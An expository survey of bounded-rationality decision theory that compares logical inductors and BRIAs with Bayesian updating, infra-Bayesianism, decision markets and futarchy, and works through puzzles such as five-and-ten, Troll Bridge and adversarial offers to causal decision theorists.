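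### Beliefs and choices

Logical inductors and BRIAs both learn by letting many simple rules compete with limited money, but an inductor produces only probabilities and leaves open what to do with them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that an agent dealing with an unfamiliar program could use the inductor's price for "the other program will cooperate" as its degree of confidence before it can prove whether the program will cooperate. The agent would still need a rule for turning that confidence into an action. The obvious rule is to choose the option with the highest expected reward given that the agent takes it, but this rule has problems with options that the agent never takes.

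A BRIA makes choices but doesn't have a complete set of beliefs that could be coherent. Even where its choices imply something about probabilities, the criterion allows persistent inconsistency. For example, a BRIA can keep paying 0.24 in square-numbered rounds for the pair of tickets that always returns 0.2. If an inductor's prices for the two tickets' claims kept summing to 1.2 on square-numbered days, a trader could sell both claims each time and make unlimited money, waiting for earlier sales to settle when needed.

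Oesterheld and colleagues leave open how to combine the two theories. One could build a hypothesis for the BRIA auction from an inductor's prices. In the bets on π, the hypothesis would recommend the bet when the price of "this digit is 1" exceeds the sure payoff, and promise slightly less than that price. Otherwise it would recommend the sure payoff and promise exactly that amount. If no efficient rule can predict the digits, the hypothesis would keep its promises on average, and the BRIA would have to earn at least as much as the hypothesis promised.

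This would not make the BRIA coherent, because the agent can still follow any other hypothesis that promises a higher reward. The hypothesis would also have to run within the time limit for its class, and the known algorithm for computing an inductor's prices is much too slow for a class limited to polynomial time.

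## When every hypothesis under consideration is false: Bayesian updating compared

Logical inductors and BRIAs both avoid assuming logical omniscience. Bayesian updating can also fail badly when all of the agent's hypotheses are false, and unlimited computing power would not remove this weakness. Its main guarantees assume realisability (the "grain of truth" condition), which means that the true description of the environment is among the hypotheses. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, consider this implausible for an agent in the real world. That world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no manageable set of hypotheses is likely to include a complete description of it.

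### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in every round. A Bayesian agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.9 and that it has probability 0.1, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Before each toss, it chooses between a bet that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a sure 0.6. It sees how the coin lands either way. (This example and the calculations about it are illustrations, not published results.)

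A head is nine times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so each head multiplies the odds between them by 9 and each tail divides the odds by 9. The logarithm of the odds therefore moves up or down by ln 9, or about 2.2, with every toss. If D is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails,

probability of the 0.9 hypothesis = 9^D / (1 + 9^D).

A lead of one head makes this 0.9, and a lead of three makes it 0.9986. For a fair coin, D almost surely exceeds every bound in both directions, so the agent becomes nearly certain of each false hypothesis infinitely often. After 10,000 tosses, the lead of one side over the other averages about 80, and a lead of 80 gives odds of about 10^76 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis.

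The agent bets whenever heads are ahead, because it gives the next toss a probability of at least 0.82 of landing heads. Otherwise it takes the sure 0.6. Heads are ahead about half the time on average and the bet's true expected payoff is 0.5, so the agent's expected average payoff is about 0.55. Individual runs vary a lot because leads in coin tossing tend to last. In about one long run in five, heads are ahead more than 90% of the time, and the agent averages less than 0.51.

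A BRIA does better if H contains the hypothesis "take 0.6, promise 0.6", because by Theorem 3 it must then average at least 0.6 in the limit. It doesn't need a correct hypothesis about the coin. H could even include the Bayesian's own advice, with the Bayesian's expected rewards as promises. Each time the BRIA tested this advice on a bet, the promise would be between 0.82 and 0.9 but the average reward would be 0.5, so the advice's record would fall.

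Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. These two fit the coin equally badly, so neither is ever permanently favored, and the agent never corrects for the fact that events it considers 90% likely happen only half the time. A BRIA compares the reward each hypothesis earns with the reward it promised. The hypothesis "take the bet, promise 0.9" falls short by 0.4 per test on average, however badly the other hypotheses do.

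The failure doesn't depend on a tie. If the two hypotheses were 0.1 and 0.8, the second would fit a fair coin less badly, and the log-odds in its favour would rise by about 0.29 per toss on average. The agent would become permanently convinced of it, bet in nearly every round and average 0.5.

### What Bayesian updating guarantees

The obvious fix is to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The agent then has a stronger guarantee than any the BRIA criterion offers. Its log loss on each outcome is ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave that outcome. If the agent initially gives a hypothesis probability w, its total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's total by at most ln(1/w).

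With three equally likely hypotheses, including the true one, the agent's excess loss is at most ln 3, or about 1.1, over all rounds. By a standard inequality, the squared errors in its probability of heads then add up to at most 0.55 in expectation. The agent bets only when that probability exceeds 0.6, an error of more than 0.1, so on average it makes at most 55 bad bets, which cost it at most 5.5 in total, however many rounds it plays. The BRIA criterion sets no such limit on early mistakes.

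The bound on log loss does not require realisability. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that it holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. But if every hypothesis is false, the bound only guarantees that the agent does nearly as well as the best of them. With the hypotheses 0.1 and 0.9, the agent's log loss approaches 1.20 per toss, compared with 0.69 for always giving heads a probability of 0.5.

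Adding hypotheses works only if the agent thinks of the right ones. An agent that considers every possible bias can learn the frequency of heads, but it won't learn that a coin alternates between heads and tails. Demski points out that a catch-all hypothesis, "I don't have a good hypothesis", makes no predictions, so Bayes' rule has nothing to update it with. If the agent let it assign 1/2 to every toss, it would be the same as the fair-coin hypothesis.

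BRIAs also depend on their hypotheses, and the criterion would guarantee little if H contained no good advice with reliable promises. But this requirement is easier to meet than the Bayesian one, because a hypothesis only has to be right about the reward for the option it recommends. For example, "the sure 0.6 is worth at least 0.6" is true however the coin behaves.

### When wealth acts as a posterior

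In one kind of market, the wealth that determines which rules to trust behaves exactly like a Bayesian probability. Beygelzimer and colleagues study bettors who follow the Kelly criterion, staking the fraction of their wealth that maximises its long-run growth. The effect is the same as if each bettor divided all their money between the outcomes in proportion to their beliefs, and those who backed the right outcome shared the whole pot in proportion to their stakes on it.

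Suppose two bettors each have 0.5, and give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The first puts 0.45 on heads and 0.05 on tails, and the second does the reverse. If the coin lands heads, the first bettor gets 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 of the pot and the second gets 0.1. The Bayesian's probabilities for the two hypotheses after one head are the same. In general, if bettor i has a share wᵢ of the wealth and gave probability pᵢ to what happened, then

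new share of i = wᵢpᵢ / (sum of wⱼpⱼ over all bettors j).

This is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of probability. The price of a ticket that pays 1 for heads is the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' beliefs, which is also the Bayesian's prediction. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with different beliefs. After 10 heads in 15 tosses, bettors with beliefs near 2/3 held most of the wealth, and the distribution of wealth closely matched the Bayesian posterior. The market also explains the bound on log loss, since a bettor who predicted much better than the market would end up with more money than all the bettors have in total, which is impossible.

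The BRIA auction differs from Kelly betting in several ways. Only the winner pays, and its wealth changes by the reward minus the bid, whereas a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by a factor every round. A hypothesis in the auction also never bids more than it promises, so wealth beyond that amount doesn't increase its influence. A Kelly bettor who falls behind by 80 tosses in the coin example is left with about 10^-76 of the pot, and needs 80 more tosses in its favor than against it to catch up. In the auction, a hypothesis that falls behind eventually receives enough in allowances to pay for another test.

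A small change to the betting rule can make a market depart from Bayesian updating. Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated cautious bettors, who stake only a fifth of the Kelly amount, and found that the price gave more weight to recent tosses. This caution would help with the fair coin. Suppose the 0.9 bettor owns nearly everything. A head then multiplies the ratio of that bettor's wealth to the other's by about 1.22, and a tail multiplies it by about 0.38. One of each cuts the ratio by more than half, whereas with full Kelly bets the two would cancel. This pulls the price back towards 0.5, even though neither bettor believes the coin is fair. However, the market learns more slowly when one of the bettors is right.

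### Partial hypotheses and old evidence

Suppose every tenth toss lands heads and the others are fair. In every tenth round, one of a BRIA's hypotheses can recommend the bet and promise 1, and in the other rounds it can abstain by promising 0. A BRIA that covers both this hypothesis and "take 0.6, promise 0.6" must average at least 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to every observation. A hypothesis that is right about every tenth toss must therefore also predict the other nine, and if it predicts them poorly, it may lose probability to other hypotheses. The number of complete hypotheses also grows quickly. Ten separate questions with two possible answers each require 20 partial hypotheses, but 2^10 = 1,024 complete ones. A Bayesian can avoid listing them all if the questions are independent, but in general they aren't.

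Some defenders of logical induction argue that this makes markets a better model of science than Bayesian updating. A theory of planetary motion makes no predictions about heredity, and nobody counts that against it. Scientists also rarely start with a list of theories that includes the true one. Much of their work is inventing theories, which they then come to trust as the theories correctly predict new results.

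A Bayesian who thinks of a new hypothesis can work out how probable it made every past observation and give it full credit for them. In the BRIA auction, by contrast, a new hypothesis starts with no wealth. Its recommendations can draw on old data, but it can earn rewards only in later rounds. This guards against theories fitted to the data after the fact, since anyone who has seen 100 tosses can write down a rule that "predicts" all of them.

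However, Bayesians can guard against such theories with a complexity penalty. Suppose a hypothesis loses half its initial probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A hypothesis that lists the 100 results needs about 100 bits, so the penalty divides its initial probability by about 2^100. It also makes the data 2^100 times as likely as the fair-coin hypothesis does, so the two factors cancel. A rule that needed only 20 bits and fitted just as well would end up about 2^80 times as probable as either, which is justified because it compresses the data. With this penalty, Bayesians don't need to treat old evidence differently from new.

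This answers the objection for an agent that can measure complexity. Scientists usually can't, because a theory's predictions depend on background assumptions that can hide a lot of complexity. Judging a theory only by its new predictions reduces this problem but discards information. General relativity explained a known irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and physicists counted this strongly in its favour. A market that rewarded only later predictions would have given the theory no credit for it. Scientific practice seems to lie somewhere between the two approaches.

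Wealth also doesn't measure how true a hypothesis is. If a successful hypothesis's wealth is split among ten nearly identical copies, each is as accurate as the original but has a tenth of the wealth. Bayesian probability divides in the same way, but adding the copies' probabilities gives the probability that one of them is true. In the BRIA auction, even the total wealth can mislead, because hypotheses can't pool their bids, so ten copies with 0.1 each can't bid 0.6 together. Wealth also depends on how much a hypothesis bids, since one whose rewards always equal its bids makes no profit.

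### Changing one's mind by thinking

On the strict Bayesian view, an agent's probabilities change only when it observes something, and it then becomes certain of what it observed. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected this and called his alternative radical probabilism. His best-known rule covers uncertain evidence. If an observation makes A likely to degree c without making it certain, the new probability of B is

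c × P(B given A) + (1 − c) × P(B given not A).

Suppose the agent in the coin example sees the first toss in poor light and becomes 80% sure that it landed heads. Its probability for the 0.9 hypothesis should then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it had seen heads clearly, that probability would have been 0.9.

This rule still assumes "rigidity", meaning that the observation leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* notes that Jeffrey denied that rigidity always holds. Further thought can violate it. A chess player who keeps analysing, as in Good's example, might lower White's chance of winning if queens are exchanged from 0.7 to 0.4 before any exchange has happened.

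Demski connects radical probabilism with logical induction, where non-Bayesian changes in belief are routine because the agent keeps computing. The usual argument against such changes is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who plans to make them, but this requires the bookmaker to know in advance how the agent will change its mind. An agent that is still calculating often can't know this itself, and a bookmaker with no more computing power may not be able to predict it either.

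Even an agent that gives up the Bayesian rule should not keep changing its mind in a way that others can exploit forever. The Bayesian with the fair coin does. Whenever tails are one ahead, a bookmaker can buy a ticket on the 0.9 hypothesis from it for 0.1, then sell the ticket back for 0.9 when heads are next one ahead. This happens about 20 times on average in the first 10,000 tosses, for a profit of 0.8 each time. If either of the Bayesian's hypotheses were true, its beliefs would almost surely settle down, so it assigns zero probability to beliefs that swing forever. That shows its beliefs are consistent, but the bookmaker can still exploit them.

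*Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that Jeffrey's view can meet two challenges. The first is that if probabilities are subjective, it seems inconsistent to call some judgements better than others. The logical induction criterion suggests one answer, since it leaves an agent's early probabilities free but still rules out exploitable ones. The second is that a decision theory built on this view doesn't tell people what they ought to do. This challenge is harder to answer with logical induction, which doesn't determine which action to choose.

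### Infra-Bayesianism: hypotheses as sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, makes hypotheses less specific so that they are more likely to be true. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a model gives each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The set is convex, so it also contains every mixture of its members. The environment may use a different distribution from the set each round, even in response to the agent's earlier actions, and the model counts as true as long as the environment never uses one outside the set. The agent prefers the action with the highest worst-case expected reward.

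This turns the two false hypotheses about the coin into a true model, because the smallest convex set that contains 0.1 and 0.9 is the whole range between them, which includes the true probability of 0.5. In the worst case the bet is worth 0.1, so the agent takes the sure 0.6 every time.

An agent using the same model would be much too cautious if the sure payoff were 0.3, because it would still refuse a bet worth 0.5. Learning can correct this if the agent also considers narrower models that are also true of a fair coin, such as one in which the probability of heads always lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret against every model it considers will do about as well as the most optimistic true model guarantees, so this agent would come to average at least 0.45. Similarly, a BRIA's rewards must match the highest promises that prove reliable.

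Regret here is the reward that the best action guarantees under a true model, minus the agent's expected reward in the worst environment the model allows. Appel and Kosoy prove that in two settings regret grows roughly in proportion to √T over T rounds, so average regret shrinks like 1/√T. In the first setting, linear equations relate actions and outcomes. In the second, the agent moves through a fixed number of states in repeated episodes, and the environment can influence every move. The best earlier bound for the second setting grew like T^(2/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret becomes 10 times smaller, while the old one becomes less than 5 times smaller. These rates are a clear advantage over the BRIA criterion, which has none. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret in the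 second setting.

Part of the method closely resembles the theories in which rules compete for money. The agent learns from a prediction market in which each model has a bettor that profits when the market's predictions don't fit the model. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates reward, because predictions can fit a true model and still be too high. If a model guarantees at least 0.7 from an action that yields 0.8, for example, a prediction of 0.9 fits the model. The ban on overestimation plays a similar role for BRIAs. In the setting with states, the proof also uses partial models that are much like a BRIA's hypotheses. They recommend one action in each state, set a minimum for how well it will turn out, and place no limits on the outcomes of other actions.

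Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also sometimes loses 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that gave such worlds a probability of 1% had a median regret of 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

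This is weak evidence about what happens when every hypothesis is false, because the Bayesian did consider risky worlds but thought them unlikely. It does show a drawback of worst-case reasoning, since in a safe world the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding the better arm in case it was a trap. A BRIA would have to learn to use that arm, because a hypothesis that recommends it and promises slightly less than 0.7 would prove reliable. In a risky world, though, the BRIA would have to keep testing any hypothesis that recommended the trapped arm and promised more than the BRIA expected to get.

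## The five-and-ten problem: learning about actions never taken

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10. It wants as much money as possible, and nothing else depends on what it takes. Even in this almost trivial choice, the agent can fail if it acts on a logical inductor's probabilities in the obvious way, by choosing the option with the highest expected reward given that it takes that option.

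The problem comes from the option the agent doesn't take. In logic, a false statement implies every statement. An agent that could prove it will take $5 could therefore also prove "if I take $10, I get nothing", which would seem to justify taking $5. Decision theorists call this a spurious proof. An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs still has the problem, because experience never corrects what it expects from an action it never takes.

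### A rich trader and its refunded bets

Oesterheld and colleagues credit Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, with pointing out why a theory of bounded choice built on a logical inductor's probabilities fails. In Garrabrant's 2017 construction, an agent chooses each day between $5 and $10, and its reward is the amount taken divided by 10, so $5 gives 0.5 and $10 gives 1. The agent takes $5 if the inductor's expected reward is higher given that it takes $5 than given that it takes $10, and it takes $10 otherwise. With some logical inductors, this agent settles on $5 forever.

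The construction uses conditional bets, which a trader can assemble from ordinary shares. Suppose "the agent takes $10" has a price of 0.2, and "the agent takes $10 and gets 1" has a price of 0.05. These prices imply a probability of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 that the agent gets 1 given that it takes $10. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share of the second statement for 0.05 and sell a quarter of a share of the first for the same amount. If the agent takes $10, the trader gains 0.75 if the agent gets 1 and loses 0.25 otherwise. If the agent takes $5, both statements are false and the trader neither gains nor loses, so the bet is in effect cancelled.

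Garrabrant's inductor starts with one trader that owns most of the money. This trader uses conditional bets to hold the expected reward near 0.5 if the agent takes $5, and near 0 if it takes $10. The agent therefore takes $5 and gets 0.5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets on $5 were accurate and the market refunds its bets on $10, so it can do the same the next day. Other traders may correctly predict that $10 pays 1, but they have too little money to move the price far, and the market refunds their bets too.

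None of this violates the logical induction criterion. An inductor learns to give "the agent takes $10 and doesn't get 1" a price near 0. But the price of "the agent takes $10" also goes to 0, and the ratio of two vanishing prices can be anything. If the two prices are 0.00099 and 0.001, each is within 0.001 of the truth, but their ratio implies a 99% chance that the agent doesn't get 1 if it takes $10.

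A reply to Garrabrant showed how to fix this example. The agent can easily prove that taking $10 gives a reward of 1. Suppose the inductor gives probability 1 to everything it has already proved, and keeps its prices consistent under "and", "or" and "not". Then "the agent takes $10 and gets 1" must have the same price as "the agent takes $10", so the probability of getting 1 conditional on taking $10 is 1 whenever it is defined. However, the fix doesn't help when the agent can't prove what reward each option gives and has to generalise from experience, which is mainly when it needs an inductor.

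Another suggestion was to fund traders who bet that each action has at least some small probability. This fails because the rich trader loses money only when the agent takes $10. The construction shows that the criterion alone can't guarantee a sensible choice between $5 and $10. It is a worst case, though, and a typical inductor may not behave this way.

### Forced exploration

The direct remedy is to make the agent take every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action that the inductor assigns a probability below some small ε, and otherwise compares expectations as before. If the inductor becomes too confident that the agent will take $5, the agent takes $10. This settles some bets on $10, and the rich trader loses money on them. Eventually, the agent takes $10 in all but about a fraction ε of rounds.

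Forced exploration costs little when the worse option is still worth $5, but other options can be disastrous. An agent that explores a disastrous option 1% of the time will cause, on average, 10 disasters in 1,000 choices. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an agent with forced exploration would eventually press.

An exploratory action may also have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, because one may be easier for others to predict. For example, a chess player who tries an unusual opening once a year catches opponents unprepared, so the results overstate how well the opening would work if the player used it regularly and opponents prepared for it. Garrabrant describes a form of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor no stronger than the agent, in which exploration misleads the agent in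 this way.

### Decision markets

People face the same problem when they use betting markets to make decisions. The economist Robin Hanson proposed running a separate market for each option, in which traders bet on what will happen if the decision maker chooses it. After the decision, the organiser cancels all bets on the rejected options.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how this rewards dishonesty. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who agrees with the figure for B but believes A's chance is 70% can profit only by correcting the market for A. But if the expert just raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B and cancels the bets on A. The expert does better by also pushing B below 70%, so that the manager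 hires A. The false prediction about B costs the expert nothing, because the bets on B are then cancelled.

They prove that a market can give experts a strict incentive to be honest only if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the final predictions are. If an option has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any given prediction, so no scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for both.

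When every option has some chance of being chosen, dividing the score by the probability of the chosen option restores good incentives. If the manager hires A with probability 5%, predictions about A count 20 times as much when that happens, so on average they count as much as if the market always settled. The manager must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse, and must have enough money to pay the multiplied scores. The manager's largest possible loss grows without limit as the probability of any option approaches 0.

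Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) objected that conditional prices don't measure what a decision would cause. The dispute revived in 2025, when the blogger Dynomight published *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*.

Dynomight's main example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser will toss whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per share if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader may pay more for coin B if the market will probably learn which kind of coin it is before closing, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

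Someone then ran this market on the forecasting site Manifold, with the nature of coin B due to be revealed a day before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid coin B up to about 90%. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which careful design can limit and which doesn't discredit elections in general.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices were misleading but blames this on information arriving after traders set prices and before the organiser decides. He recommends letting insiders trade and deciding as soon as the prices are in. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the organiser can run a market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

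The timing matters. Suppose the market for the two coins is equally likely to close before or after coin B's nature is revealed. If B has the higher price until the reveal, a bet on B stands with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795 and wins with probability 0.59. Its fair price is therefore 0.59/0.795, or about 0.74, and if the market closes early, the organiser tosses the worse coin. This shouldn't happen with Hanson's procedure.

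But better timing wouldn't stop Garrabrant's rich trader, whose prices are wrong even though no information arrives between the bets and the choice. So8res, commenting on Dynomight's post, raised a similar worry about a rich manipulator who wants the worse option to win. Better-informed traders can't win the manipulator's money over time, because bets on the rejected option never settle.

Random choice would address this only if it includes the rejected options. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted, because cancelling a planned change is easier than making an unplanned one. This settles some bets about what happens if things stay as they are, but a good proposal that the market always undervalues would still never be tried.

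*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes cancelling all bets 99.9% of the time and letting the decision maker use the prices freely in those cases. The rest of the time, the decision would be made at random and the bets would count. Because bets would count so rarely, the stakes would have to be about 1,000 times larger to attract traders. According to the post, this is affordable because an insurer could cover a 0.1% chance of paying out $10 million for about $10,010. Critics replied that traders would want extra pay for the risk and for tying up their money.

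### Troll Bridge

Exploration has a further problem if the agent can reason about its own program. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes a problem whose analysis is mostly due to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or not cross, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and that is worth −10. (The version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has no troll. One action pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other action pays 5.)

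Suppose the agent takes the action with the higher expected value, but also follows the "chicken rule", which tells it to take any action that it is certain it won't take. This rule guards against spurious proofs, since an agent that proved it wouldn't take $10 would then take it. The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as a bad reason. If the agent is certain of everything it can prove, it can reason as follows:

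1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives −10, and it crosses anyway.
2. Its expected value for crossing is then −10, which is worse than 0, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does give −10.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing gives −10, then crossing gives −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, any theory that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. The agent can therefore prove that crossing gives −10, and it doesn't cross.

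The agent refuses however small the danger is. Even if the explosion cost only 0.000001, it would give up the 10 to avoid it.

One commenter thought this reasoning was sane, because an agent that can cross only if its logic has failed has good reason to expect trouble on the bridge. In reply, Demski compared the agent to a chess player who assumes that only a mad player would make a certain move, and that a mad player would play the rest of the game badly. Such a player may reject a good move without looking at what it does. Demski's objection seems right for an agent that can weigh probabilities. An agent that acts only on proofs has more excuse for reasoning this way, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

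Random exploration doesn't help, because the troll can treat it as another bad reason to cross. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the argument above. A simpler learner that ignores proofs can do better if it starts out expecting crossing to go well, because it then crosses deliberately and its rewards confirm the expectation.

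### Demski's account of counterfactuals

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* tries to block this argument by distinguishing two kinds of expectation. A conditional expectation is what the agent expects on learning that it takes an action. A counterfactual expectation is what it thinks would happen if it took the action. Demski argues that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from an agent whose two expectations differ, so they should be equal in practice. But the agent should not compute the counterfactual expectation from the conditional one.

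On Troll Bridge, suppose the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10, and it acts on the counterfactual one. Step 2 of the argument then fails. If the agent could prove that crossing gives −10, its conditional expectation would have to fall, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. It could then cross for a good reason, and the bridge would be safe. Without step 2, Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the agent never finds a proof that crossing gives −10. Its conditional expectation therefore stays at 10 too, and the two expectations would differ only if it found such a proof.

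A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll punishes everyone who doesn't decide by conditional expectations, and that those who do never cross. Nobody could then cross safely, so failing to cross would not be a fault.

The account still has to explain why the two expectations would agree. Demski hopes the agent can learn to make them agree, but the obvious learning rule is too weak. It requires only that the counterfactual expectation for the action taken match what happened. Bets about the other actions then stay open, and their prices depend on what the richest traders believe, so a trader with accurate views can permanently lose money on them. Demski would prefer something closer to refunded bets, but with one change: a proof that an action leads to an outcome wouldn't force the price of the outcome given the action up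 to 1. This change departs from the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio.

Demski had not found a way to construct such bets, and expected that they would still need the chicken rule. Demski also left open what would make the two expectations converge and how the theory would perform on other decision problems, but nevertheless called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled". That seems optimistic when the central definition is missing.

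The proposal would also replace forced exploration. The agent would experiment only when it judged the information worth the risk, so it would not have to press the world-destroying button. It would then need another guarantee that it learns enough, perhaps based on the assumption that no action is catastrophic.

### How a BRIA learns to take $10

A BRIA doesn't need to know what reward an untaken option would have yielded. Suppose an agent always takes $5, receives a reward of 0.5 and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take $10, promise 1" promises more than the agent's estimate in every round. The agent can test this hypothesis only by taking $10, and every test yields the promised 1, so it never gets the evidence it needs to keep rejecting the hypothesis. By Theorem 3, a BRIA must therefore take $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

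In the auction this can happen quickly. Suppose the list has only two hypotheses, "take $5, promise 0.5" followed by "take $10, promise 1", and the first wins ties. Under the example allowance schedule, the second has about 0.512 to bid by round 20, enough to outbid the first. It wins, keeps the reward of 1, and can bid its full promise from then on.

Unlike in Garrabrant's construction, a rich hypothesis can't block the better option here, because it can only bid for the agent to take the option it recommends, not bet against other options. The hypothesis "take $5, promise 0.5" never bids more than 0.5, however rich it is. A hypothesis that recommended $5 and promised 1 could tie with the better one and might win the ties, but it would lose 0.5 each time it won, so a wealth of 1,000 would run out after about 2,000 such rounds.

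The drawback is that the agent must act on promises it has not yet tested. If a hypothesis in H recommends Demski's button and keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must eventually press it, just as every BRIA eventually pulls the lever that ruins all later rounds.

A BRIA can also cross a version of Troll Bridge with rewards between 0 and 1, provided that crossing always succeeds. Although some hypothesis might recommend staying because of the argument from Löb's theorem, that argument can't lower the record of a hypothesis that recommends crossing. But if the troll can recognise tests and blows up the bridge only in those rounds, every test fails, and a BRIA may stay on its side forever even though it could have crossed safely in other rounds.

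Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could construct BRIAs by combining logical inductors with random or pseudorandom choice, though they don't think a theory should require rational agents to randomise. Exploring at a fixed rate would not be enough, because an agent that takes $5 in 1% of rounds averages 0.995, and a BRIA must average 1 in the limit. The exploration rate would have to shrink to 0, but slowly enough that the agent never stops trying each option.

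## An offer that pays only if the agent was going to refuse it

Oesterheld and colleagues use a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer to show how a prediction can make a theory of choice fail. The agent chooses between a₀, which pays 1/2 for certain, and a₁, which pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses a₀ when run on this problem, and 0 otherwise. They admit that the offer is extreme and unrealistic, and chose it because it is simple.

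Suppose a deterministic, logically omniscient agent always takes the option it knows pays more. If its program chooses a₀, then a₁ pays 1 and the agent should take a₁. If its program chooses a₁, then a₁ pays 0 and the agent should take a₀. Either way, the agent would have to choose differently from its own program, which is impossible, so no such agent can exist.

A BRIA has no such difficulty. By Theorem 3, its average reward must in the limit be at least the 1/2 that a₀ guarantees. Since a₁ yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, the BRIA learns to take a₀ in all but a vanishing share of rounds and to expect a reward of 1/2.

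But in each of those rounds, the option the agent turned down is labelled as paying 1. Philosophers and learning theorists have separately argued about whether turning it down is a mistake.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

The offer is a simplified version of one that *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses against a leading theory of rational choice. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

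Whichever box the buyer takes contains $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 and the buyer loses $0.25 on average. Evidential decision theory values an option by the payoff the agent expects given that it takes that option, so it recommends buying nothing.

Causal decision theory values an option by its effects, and the buyer's choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. A buyer who follows the theory therefore estimates the probability that each box is full without treating their own choice as evidence. Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box is full, so the two probabilities add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so the buyer pays $1 for it. Once they have paid, their choice is evidence that the box is probably empty, and they regret the purchase.

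The seller can turn the expected loss into a certain one by offering on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. On Monday, the causal buyer treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 by it, so the buyer pays the $0.20 to cancel. The buyer could have kept that money by refusing both offers.

The offer still works if the seller predicts correctly only 55% of the time, provided she puts $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. The causal buyer values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box they take is worth about $0.95 on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

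Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, reaches a similar conclusion with a case called the Frustrater. The agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor put all $100 in B if she predicted A, and all of it in A if she predicted B. If she predicted the envelope, she put $50 in each box. However the agent divides its belief between these possibilities, the causal values of the two boxes add up to $100. At least one box is worth $50 or more, so causal decision theory never recommends the envelope.

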